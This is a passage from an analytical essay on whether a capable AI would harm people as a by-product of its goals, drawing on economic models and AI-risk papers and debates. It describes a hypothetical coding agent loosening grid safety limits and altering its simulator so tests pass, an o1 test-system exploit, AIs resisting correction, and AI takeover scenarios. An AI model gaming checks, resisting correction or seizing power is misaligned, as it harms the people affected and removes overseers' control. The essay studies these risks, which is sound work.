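In Becker's model, an offender's decision to commit a crime depends on the size of his lawful earnings, *w*, but not on their source. He would decide the same way whether he earned the money by teaching or by running a factory that poisoned a river. The model doesn't predict the harm he does in earning *w*, because that harm is a by-product of his lawful work rather than an alternative to it.

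Suppose an agent has 100 hours to spend. Theft nets 50 units an hour, and the victims lose the same amount. Income from honest work depends on the agent's productivity, and each unit of output does 0.2 units of harm to bystanders, who cannot make the agent pay. The agent is indifferent to both kinds of harm and chooses whichever activity brings in more.

| Output per hour of work | What the agent does | What it gains | Harm by theft | Harm as a by-product |
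|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Steals | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 100 | Works | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 250 | Works | 25,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | Works | 100,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The opportunity-cost argument is right about theft in this example. The agent stops stealing once it can earn more than 50 an hour, and it never starts again. Total harm drops from 5,000 to about 1,000 at that point, but each further unit of productivity adds 20 units of harm. At a productivity of 250, the agent does as much harm as it did when it was stealing, and at 1,000 it does four times as much.

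Someone who had watched the agent's productivity rise only from 20 to 100 would have seen total harm fall by 60 per cent, and might reasonably have expected it to keep falling. Yudkowsky warned Caplan against this sort of inference. He accepted that technology had so far been good for people, but argued that an asteroid heading for Earth would be no less dangerous because living standards had been rising for centuries. The comparison is useful only to someone who already has a reason to expect the trend to reverse. Here the reason is that the agent no longer steals, so harm from theft can't fall any further, while its output keeps growing.

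Opportunity cost also affects how careful the agent is. It produces nothing while it is preventing harm, so each hour spent that way means giving up 100 units of output at a productivity of 100 and 1,000 units at a productivity of 1,000. Suppose the agent now minds harm to others as much as a loss of its own, and that an hour spent inspecting its drains prevents 300 units of harm. The inspection is worth the time at a productivity of 100 but not at 1,000, even though the agent cares about others just as much in both cases.

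That result depends on how well the precautions scale. If an hour of inspection prevented a tenth of the harm, it would save about 200 units at the lower productivity and about 2,000 at the higher one. In both cases the saving would be about twice what the agent gave up by spending the hour on inspection, so the agent would be equally careful. This may be the more realistic assumption for an AI, since a system that is very good at designing factories is probably also good at designing filters. But an agent that is indifferent to the harm would still take no precautions, because even the easiest one would use resources to prevent something the agent doesn't care about.

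### What would reverse the result

Total harm in the example is hours times output per hour times harm per unit of output. Hours and harm per unit stay fixed, so total harm rises in proportion to output per hour. It would fall only if harm per unit fell by a larger factor than output per hour rose.

If productivity rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, total harm falls only if harm per unit drops from 0.2 to below 0.02. If harm per unit fell to 0.05, each unit would do a quarter of the harm it did before, but total harm would still rise to 2.5 times its original level. If it fell to 0.01, total harm would halve. Better technology could plausibly produce either outcome.

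The agent might also work less. A person who could earn 1,000 an hour might go home after ten hours, and would then do no more harm than someone who earned 100 an hour and worked all 100 hours. A paperclip maximizer would keep going because it never has enough paperclips. An AI with a limited task, such as making a thousand paperclips, would be more like the person who goes home.

A regulator could also charge the agent one unit for every unit of harm. An agent producing 1,000 an hour would then owe 200 an hour, and it would adopt any precaution that cost less than the charges the precaution avoided, even if it didn't care about the bystanders. This is the usual economic remedy for an externality. It requires someone who can measure the harm and collect the money, and people might not be able to collect from a superintelligence.

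An aligned AI can also cause this kind of harm. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a scenario she considers likely, in which AI gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they do not own or do not care about. She finds the usual categories for AI disasters less helpful here. The bad outcome is people's goal in a case of misuse and the AI's goal in a case of misalignment, while an accident involves an error. In Grace's scenario, the AI might do exactly what its owners asked, and the owners might not wish anyone harm.

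### Optimizing an incomplete objective

The 100-hour example assumes a rate of harm without explaining where it comes from. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer an explanation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, arguing that when resources are limited, a system that pursues an incomplete version of what people want will tend to use up whatever its objective leaves out. They compare its designers to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because the wish included his food.

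In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives the robot a scoring rule that depends on J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the score as high as possible.

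Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would increase the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the result as the sum of these four quantities. The squares of the quantities can add up to no more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system on revenue and engagement alone.

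Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. It then raises revenue and engagement together and lowers diversity and well-being as far as the limit requires.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
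| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. The value to the designers rises at first, because they had too little revenue and engagement to begin with, but it ends lower than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designers might have put in the score.

The damage in these figures is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimizing any incomplete score will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Given some further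 technical assumptions, this condition holds when an extra unit of any attribute becomes less valuable, relative to the resources it uses, as the attribute grows.

Most of the harm in this model is more like the harm to the farmer's meadow than the harm to his stream, because the system can free attention for advertising only by reducing diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a more destructive robot, which would ruin a great deal of something its score omits for a tiny gain in that score, and the only safe response to it is to switch it off at once. They then assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains require.

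The opportunity-cost argument gives no reason to think such a robot is safe, because the robot's "honest work" is raising the score, and a more capable robot reaches the floor sooner.

One remedy is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in its score would be a real improvement. But the robot would then have to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Another remedy is to keep changing the score. In the recommender example, the designers could stop the system when all four attributes reached 5, or tell it to start protecting diversity. This works if the robot is efficient, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, and does not hinder them from changing its objective. In the model, combining regular updates with protection for omitted attributes would lead to the best possible outcome.

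Caplan's doubts bear on the condition about speed. If he is right that capabilities will grow gradually, people have a better chance of correcting an incomplete objective before the attributes it omits fall very far. The other condition may fail in Russell's coffee robot example, because a robot that resists being turned off may also resist being given a new objective.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive overall but raised concerns about whether the results apply to current systems and about how hard the conditions are to follow. One reviewer summarised the theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad state exists. It therefore matters a great deal how bad the worst possible state is. The worst case is a dull website if the omitted attribute is the variety of posts on it, but famine if the omitted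 attribute is the amount of food that reaches people.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if designers fix its objective in advance and that objective scores outcomes but ignores how the agent brings them about. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives are benign. They also think that earlier work, including a 2003 essay by Bostrom and the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, left it unclear whether the catastrophic cases would be easy to avoid.

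Marklund and colleagues contrast two humanoid robots. The first runs on an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues a randomly generated objective. It does everything it can to bring about whatever scores highly, which may look nothing like the world people know. They conclude that the danger comes from competence, not incompetence. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the two robots' outcomes.

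Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

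This is a clear case of by-product harm, because the agent's plan would work at least as well if no customer ever lost power. If the objective penalizes the number of outages and not the number of people affected, one enormous blackout lowers the agent's score no more than one brief local shutdown.

A designer who foresaw this could add a rule against changing the limits. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a particular fault once they know about it, but think there are too many possible faults to list in advance. Yudkowsky similarly warned Caplan that blocking one bad behaviour may lead the system to a very similar one that the designers failed to block.

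Marklund and colleagues put a number on the difficulty. They ask how many bits of information about people's real preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe, and prove that the number is at least

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value that an agent would achieve with a random objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designer therefore needs to list alternatives, and on average the agent would have to go through about 1/p of them to find one it could achieve.

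The paper suggests that describing one possible future of a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But the formula can also give quite small numbers. If the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and the term for the random objective is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or p is much smaller than that.

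The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since anyone who learns that people hate blackouts in January can guess how they feel about blackouts in February. The paper partly addresses this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. It shows that the bound stays just as large if similar outcomes are always possible or impossible together, but leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Until someone does that work, the result is better evidence that a flawed objective could lead to catastrophe than that it usually would.

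Limiting the agent's capabilities changes the result. According to a theorem called Goldilocks' Law, even with very little information about people's preferences, there is some objective and some limit on the agent's capabilities that will leave people better off than they were without the AI, provided that some of the harmless starting policies are better than others. In practice, developers can limit a system by keeping it close to its original behaviour or stopping its training early. The theorem does not specify where to stop, and stopping early also gives up some of the benefits of a more capable system.

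Both mathematical models assume an agent that fully optimizes a fixed objective, and real AI systems may not behave like that. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2016 text, who had bet him $10 against $1,000 that AI would not destroy the world, rejected the whole argument, saying that real AIs would not pursue a goal in the sense it requires. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that developers often train a system for a limited time and then release it with its parameters frozen, so it is not explicitly optimizing anything while people use it. They leave open whether such a system might still act as though it were.

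## The view that an indifferent AI would leave people alone or could be paid to

Some people accept that a superintelligence might give human welfare no weight, but doubt that this would be deadly. Most people give no thought to ants, and ants are still abundant. An indifferent AI might go somewhere else, or it might find that sparing people would take almost none of its resources. If its work did harm people as a side effect, they might be able to pay it to be more careful.

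### Ants, plankton and the Milky Way

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, expects superintelligent AIs to take little interest in people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says they will mostly be interested in one another, just as frogs are in other frogs. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and he points out that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

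He also expects AIs to leave Earth. According to Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017), he told the Guardian that they would "march out to where the resources are" and colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. In a talk covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he made the same point about energy, saying that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

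The comparison with ants is less reassuring than it sounds, because a builder can pour concrete over an anthill without having any interest in ants. Ants survive as a group because they live almost everywhere and people build on only a small part of the land. People live on only one planet, so they are in much the same position as a single colony.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber expects AIs to have many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and thinks that physical resources will help determine which kinds of AI multiply. If so, an AI that left Earth's resources alone might lose ground to one that used them. He also may not always have expected AIs to ignore people, since a 2017 headline in The Hindu attributes the opposite prediction to him: *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*.

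A broader version of this argument is based on how species treat one another. People protect honeybees because they need pollinators. They swim away from jellyfish, which is easier than exterminating them, and they ignore plankton. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young, perhaps because the monkeys help them find rodents. Cooperation, avoidance and inattention are far more common than extermination. Greater capability would make it easier for a species to exterminate others, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so on this view it is no reason to expect a different mix of these behaviors.

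That last step resembles Barnett's point about mosquitoes, and it makes sense for an agent choosing between killing a rival and avoiding it. By-product harm involves no such choice. People's inattention leaves plankton safe only where human activity doesn't reach them, and rainforest animals have suffered from the same inattention. An AI that wanted to make the Earth perfectly spherical for a physics experiment would be similarly indifferent to people. The harm depends on how much the agent does and where, and a more capable agent can do more.

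Counting species also gives a misleading base rate. Most of the ocean species that people ignore live in places people have no use for. An AI would start out in data centres owned by people, using the same electricity grid and land as people.

Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a truly indifferent AI would take both Earth and the asteroids, so long as it got more energy out of Earth than it spent getting it. Even if it had no use for people's bodies, it might enclose the Sun in energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), and Earth would freeze. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to defend everything it had built against a rival.

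Living things would be a trivial source of fuel for an AI that already had the Sun's full output, but they could matter to one that was still confined to Earth and in a hurry to leave. Soares recalls, from a figure he hasn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, the whole biosphere holds about ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is as much energy as the Sun emits in all directions in about 0.4 milliseconds.

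The worry about a rival is a case of obstacle removal, and as with the farmer's wolves, there may be a harmless way to deal with it. An AI that could enclose the Sun could presumably monitor every data centre on Earth. The frozen planet is harder to dismiss because the AI could cause it without having any use for people or fearing them. As with the farmer's meadow, the AI would have just as much sunlight if people had never existed, but it can't leave them their share without giving up some of its own.

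### What a hole in the Dyson sphere would cost

That share is very small, and Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), works out how small. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², and Earth catches πr² of it, so its share is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he is not going to do it just for that reason.

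Several commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to things he cares about. He could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and the example is about whether he wants to. Suppose sparing people would use resources the AI values at c, and it values the result at v. It will spare them if v is greater than c. The solar system is so large that c is tiny, but if the AI is indifferent and gets nothing else out of sparing people, v is zero, which is still less than c.

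An indifferent AI might have other reasons to spare people. One commenter argued that taking people apart for their atoms would mean overcoming their resistance and breaking laws, and that it would give the AI a reputation for violence among other AIs. Other atoms would serve almost as well, so even a small disadvantage could outweigh the benefit of taking human ones. This is a good reply to the claim about atoms, but it is less effective against a Dyson sphere, because an AI could put up the collectors without attacking anyone, and people could resist only if they were able to reach them. Laws and other AIs might still protect Earth's sunlight, but that protection wouldn't depend on how little the AI gives up by sparing it.

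Another commenter compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. Even an owner who dislikes it has reasons to keep it, because a buyer might turn up and other collectors will be wary of someone who throws art away. The AI might likewise preserve people in case it met a more powerful civilisation that valued them. This would be a reason to keep something, but not necessarily living people on a sunlit Earth. In a further comment, an imagined AI explains that it would rather study simulated humans, which use far less sunlight.

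People might also try to earn their sunlight by trading. Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to explain why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they would succeed. Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4 hours, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either 10 hot dogs or 15 buns. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
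| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is better at making everything. But trade saves Freedonia only one hour. If it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land for its own bakeries, it would do better without the Sylvanians. The usual calculation leaves out this option because it assumes that both countries continue to exist. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars replaced them but went to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

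### How much kindness would be enough

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had ignored a better argument for human survival, made by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. Christiano thinks a misaligned AI might care very slightly about what existing weaker creatures want, rather than being perfectly indifferent, and that this could be enough for people to survive.

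He points to people as evidence. They kill cows for food, but he thinks they also care a little about what cows want, and that they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on respecting the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. He expects AIs, like people, to have a jumble of motives. The more separate motives a mind has, the more likely at least a trillionth of its concern goes to creatures like people. A concern that small would barely hinder an AI, so there would be little pressure in training to remove it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to seem kind, which makes some real kindness more likely.

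The sunlight figures show what such small fractions would buy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Share of the Sun's output spent on people | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives now |
|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | About 2.2 times as much |
| One trillionth | About 0.2 per cent |

An AI that spent a billionth of the Sun's output on people could leave Earth fully lit. Christiano says he doesn't think people would have to die at that level. At a trillionth, the planet would freeze, but people would still have about 380 terawatts, many times what the world economy uses today. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, at 100 watts each. People might therefore survive in artificial habitats, if the AI was also willing to build them and move everyone in before it dismantled Earth. For this reason, another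 commenter distinguishes between caring a little and caring enough. An AI that would pay one dollar to keep someone alive won't save them if oxygen and shelter cost two dollars.

Soares accepts that an AI could give people a decent future by spending a trillionth of its resources in exactly the right way, but he doubts it would do so. It might grant people's every wish and let them ruin themselves, as an indulgent parent might with a reckless teenager. It might also remake people into creatures whose wishes are easier to satisfy. An AI could care about what weak creatures want in many ways, but only a few would suit the creatures, and he expects it to settle on one that wouldn't.

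He also questions whether people would be safe just because preserving them would take only a small share of an AI's resources. He says he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could spend the same five dollars changing the fish into something he liked better. The AI may likewise find a more attractive use for a billionth of its resources than keeping people as they are.

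Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes noticing when help is unwelcome. If people were trying to help a weaker species that could talk, and its members said the plan was no better than murder, most people would try another plan. They wouldn't need a theory of what the species would want after long reflection.

This seems right about people, but it leaves open whether AIs would be kind in the way that people are. Soares became somewhat more open to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people and reshape them to its liking. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and objects mainly to treating those deaths as certain.

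An agent's kindness might also change as it thinks. A powerful AI could conclude that it has no reason to favour the creatures that happen to exist over happier ones it could create in their place. A strict total utilitarian would reason this way, though Christiano thinks few people would reach that conclusion. Nobody knows whether an AI's concern for others would survive the same reflection.

Christiano's argument supplies the reason Yudkowsky finds missing for an AI to give up resources to spare people, but it drops the assumption that the AI is indifferent. An AI that gives people a billionth of its concern is very slightly aligned with them. If it has no concern for them at all, people would have to pay for their safety.

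### Paying a polluter

Ronald Coase set out the economics of such payments in 1960. Suppose the farmer's drain does 80 worth of damage a year to the anglers downstream, and he could reroute it for 30 a year. If the law allows him to pollute, the anglers can pay him 50 a year to reroute it, and both sides gain. If the law protects the anglers, he will reroute it at his own expense, because compensating them would cost 80. The law determines who pays for the rerouting, but the fish survive in both cases. If rerouting cost 100, the drain would stay where it was under either rule.

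The result depends on bargaining being cheap and on both sides keeping their word, but the farmer doesn't have to care about the anglers. Thompson therefore applies it to a superintelligence that is indifferent to people and has no use for their resources, but whose activities harm them greatly. He suggests that people could bribe it to cut back, if they could define and enforce the terms cheaply enough. People have more reason to find a way to pay when the harm is greater.

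Thompson also fits pollution into his models of theft. A factory that fouls a river makes it less valuable to the people who use it and pays them nothing. He regards this as much like stealing part of the river. If people can still punish the AI, they can deter it from polluting as they would deter it from stealing. This may even be easier, because a polluter often gains little from polluting, and the expected fine need only exceed the cost of a filter.

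An AI beyond punishment is a different matter. Thompson suggests that if it were patient, it would choose a sustainable level of pollution, for the same reason that it would tax people and not rob them. That reason was the condition

d(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where d measures patience. For pollution, let S be what the AI produces in a period when it pollutes freely, T what it produces when it pollutes only a little, and s what it can produce later if its pollution has ruined people.

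Suppose S is 100 and T is 95, so the AI gives up 5 by producing cleanly. If it relies on people for a tenth of its output, s is 90 and the condition becomes 10d ≥ 5. The AI will keep the air clean if d is at least 0.5. But if machines do all the work, ruining people doesn't reduce later output, and s is also 100. The left-hand side is then zero, so however patient the AI is, it has no reason to give up 5, or even 0.01. It would avoid only pollution that damaged its own machines.

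### What people could offer, and whether the deal would hold

Bribing the AI presents a similar difficulty. In Thompson's example, the AI is self-sufficient and doesn't want what people own. People would be willing to pay more to prevent greater damage, but they can't bribe the AI unless they have something it wants. If they do, a sufficiently powerful AI might simply take it.

That leaves things an AI can't seize because they don't exist yet or because people can withhold them. Thompson's model of payment in advance, for example, relied on future zinc. People might also offer their knowledge, or a promise not to build a rival. But payment works only if the AI can't get the same thing for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares trading for sunlight to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault wanted a cookie very badly, he wouldn't pay that much when he could buy one for less in a shop.

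Bribes look more promising for an AI of moderate ability, which might want money, computing power or legal permission but be unable to take them. But such an AI is also easier to fine. People would have to organise the payment, and if they paid the AI to pollute less, everyone who breathes the cleaner air would benefit whether or not they contributed. Governments deal with this problem by taxing people, but they would have to agree on how to split the cost among themselves.

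Somebody also has to make sure the AI keeps its side of the deal. If no court can enforce it, people could pay by the year and stop if the AI breaks the deal. Suppose they pay 40 at the start of each year and clean production costs the AI 30. If the AI keeps the deal, it gains 10 a year, which is worth 10/(1 − d). If it takes the money and pollutes, it gains 40 once. Keeping the deal is better when d is at least 0.75, so patience does help here.

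Paying to prevent harm works for smoke, which people can measure and survive for a year, but not for harm that is irreversible or kills the people paying. It also fails if the AI can hide what it is doing, which a system far more capable than its inspectors probably could do.

Payments might also encourage threats. Suppose the AI can build either of two equally productive factories, one that does harm worth 20 and another that does harm worth 80 and costs 5 more to build. Without bribes, an indifferent AI builds the cleaner one because it is cheaper. If it knows that people will pay up to 60 to avoid the dirtier one, it has a reason to announce that it plans to build that one. This would be predation, because the harm would no longer be a by-product and the AI would be using people's fear of it to get their money.

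People could pay the AI to give up only what it would have done without the scheme, but they would need to know what that was, and the AI would have a strong incentive to mislead them. They could also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but the AI can disguise a threat as a building plan. Bribery can still be useful, but these problems mean it works best on agents that people can observe and partly control, unlike the AI in this argument.

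### Mohseni's model of dependence

The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) combines these points about bargaining into a single model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. People get a share x of one unit of resources, and an AI gets the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it can achieve with each unit of resources. The AI produces at its full rate if people get enough to keep working, and at a fraction θ of that rate otherwise. θ ranges from 0, for an AI that depends completely on people, to 1, for an AI that doesn't need them.

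Mohseni asks when people will be at least as well off as they were before AI. They may need fewer resources than they had then, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. If resources become ten times as productive, people need a tenth as much to be as well off as before.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people and that they can't harm it. It then gives up resources only to get their help, which is worth 1 − θ of its full output. If θ is 0.8, it would leave people up to 20 per cent of the resources, which is more than the 10 per cent they need. If θ is 0.95, it would leave them at most 5 per cent. The arrangement therefore ends once the AI is so independent of people that their help is worth less than 10 per cent of its output. Greater capability alone doesn't change this, because a more capable AI produces proportionately more both with people's help and without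 it.

An AI that depends on people may still pay them less than it could afford. If it has all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers it. If several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, it can make them compete until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni notes that a small group that controlled the supply of chips could therefore do well for a long time while everyone else lost out.

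People's other source of leverage is the damage they can do to the AI if talks fail. If the AI no longer needs them, they stay above their old standard of living only if they can destroy a larger share of its potential output than the share they need. Suppose they can do 5 units of damage. Against an AI with a capability of 10, that is half of what it could produce, far more than the required tenth. Against one with a capability of 1,000, it is half a per cent, so the damage people can threaten has to grow as fast as the AI's capability.

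Mohseni uses the same reasoning to answer the hopeful comparisons with other species. Very unequal partners do stay together, but usually because the stronger one still needs something from the weaker one or controls its reproduction. On this account, bees are safe as long as crops need pollinating. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, once free-living bacteria, which supply them with energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job that they had done. Similarly, farmers and carriers in the United States gave up most of their horses and mules when engines took over the work.

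He gives a similar answer to people who expect the law to protect them. Once people have no leverage, something else must enforce the law. If that is another AI, people's protection depends on whether it cares about them. If a constraint inside the AI makes it obey the law, that constraint is itself a form of alignment.

### How much alignment the AI would need

With both kinds of leverage gone, only the AI's concern for people can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni measures this concern by α, a number from 0 to 1. The AI gives weight α to human well-being and 1 − α to its own goal. Let b be people's level of well-being before AI, and let x now be the share of resources they need to reach that level.

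Leaving people x costs the AI κx of its goal, to which it gives weight 1 − α. In return it gets human well-being of b, to which it gives weight α. The exchange is worth making only if

αb ≥ (1 − α)κx,

which rearranges to

α ≥ κx / (κx + b).

In Mohseni's units, b is about 0.632. If people need a tenth of the resources and κ is 10, then κx is 1 and α must be at least 1/1.632, or about 0.61. If κ is 1,000, then κx is 100 and α must be at least 100/100.632, or about 0.99. These thresholds depend on the units Mohseni chose for the two kinds of value, so 0.61 doesn't mean that the AI must be 61 per cent aligned in any everyday sense. But the threshold approaches 1 as capability grows, whichever units are used.

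That approach depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value of that unit to people who have just enough to be as well off as before. The premise fails if the resources people need shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows.

| Capability κ | Minimum α if people always need a tenth of the resources | Minimum α if their required share falls as fast as κ rises |
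|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In the last column, people need a tenth of the resources, then a hundredth, then a thousandth. Mohseni doubts this could continue indefinitely, because people need some land, food and energy however good the technology is. That is true of a fixed stock of resources, but the share people need can keep falling if the AI finds more. The sunlight reaching one planet is a smaller fraction of a galaxy's energy output than of a solar system's. The requirement would still approach 1 if the AI valued each extra star as highly as the last, but not if it stopped valuing extra stars after the first few.

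Yudkowsky argues that at least some AIs will have goals of this kind. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a program that had failed to start. The model used a flaw in the test system to start the program and make it output the secret text that the test required.

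The test is evidence of persistence, which is different from having a goal without limit. The model had to find one piece of text, and had nothing more to gain after that. Companies have a commercial reason to build AIs that don't give up on hard problems, but their customers want the AIs to stop when the work is done. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with a jumble of goals probably has at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy, and that even a lazy AI might build one that isn't lazy to do its work. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how strong such a goal would be compared with a slight concern for people.

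Competition could also gradually remove that concern. In another part of the model, some AIs leave people a share of their resources while others keep everything, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If the AIs that share leave people 10 per cent, those that keep everything will spread unless penalties take at least 10 per cent of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of them would have to confiscate at least a fifth of what the caught AIs own. This is a more pessimistic version of Schmidhuber's remark that resources will determine which AIs multiply. However, developers who choose which models to copy could impose the penalty themselves.

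### If the AI takes nothing

Mohseni concedes that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they stay as well off as they were before AI, even when bargaining fails. This holds even if they have no leverage and the AI doesn't care about them. The end of mutual benefit alone therefore doesn't show that people would be worse off. The AI must also want something they use, or make something they use too expensive for them to keep.

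He also accepts that an AI with a limited goal would have little reason to harm people who cared only about their standard of living. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with even a modest goal has some reason to resist correction. In that case it needs some concern for people, however capable it is, and more if their corrections are likely to work.

So Schmidhuber could be right that AIs would leave people alone if they moved away early and wanted little from Earth. But an agent can do damage without taking anything. Mohseni mentions fighting and competition for resources as ways people might lose out. Pollution is another, but his model only divides up a fixed stock of resources and doesn't represent pollution separately. An AI bound for the asteroids would probably build its first factories and launch sites on Earth. Even if it bought the land fairly and then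 left for good, people would still have to live with the pollution from those sites.

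## Whether a catastrophe would first need a deliberate seizure of power

Suppose an AI polluted the air as a side effect of its plan. People who could still switch it off or cut its electricity would presumably do so once the damage became serious. To cause a catastrophe this way, the AI would therefore have to overcome them first, and it could hardly do that by accident.

This reply allows the opportunity-cost argument to apply to incidental harm as well. An attempt to overcome humanity might fail, and an AI that failed would lose whatever it could have gained peacefully. If that prospect deters the AI from trying, it also prevents the ruinous pollution, even though the AI never considered the pollution.

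### Seizure first, damage afterwards

If a catastrophe would first need a deliberate seizure of power, it has two stages. First, an AI takes away people's ability to stop it. This is mostly removing an obstacle, because the AI wouldn't need to do it if people had never existed, but it is also predation if the AI wants their chips or power stations. Then the AI uses the world's resources for its own goals, which can lead to more predation and to harm as a by-product.

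Suppose the farmer wants to drain a marsh, which would flood the village below. The villagers elect the council that licenses drains, so he rigs the election and then digs. The flood is a by-product, but rigging the election is a deliberate act against the villagers, and he could go to prison for it. If his dry fields already earned him a good living, he might well leave the marsh alone.

The two-stage reading assumes that people who can stop an AI will do so in time, and that they lose this ability only if an AI takes it from them. Both assumptions can be disputed, but some of the most careful accounts of AI risk centre on a seizure of power.

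Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a leading example of an argument in which catastrophe comes through AI seizing power. Its later premises are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people and that this will grow until it disempowers all of humanity. The final premise is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the report's May 2022 update, Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent.

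These premises don't cover whether people would die or what would kill them. The catastrophe is complete once people have permanently lost power, even if everyone is still alive. Carlsmith presents this as only one version of the worry about AI, so he isn't claiming that every catastrophe must begin this way.

### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after a takeover

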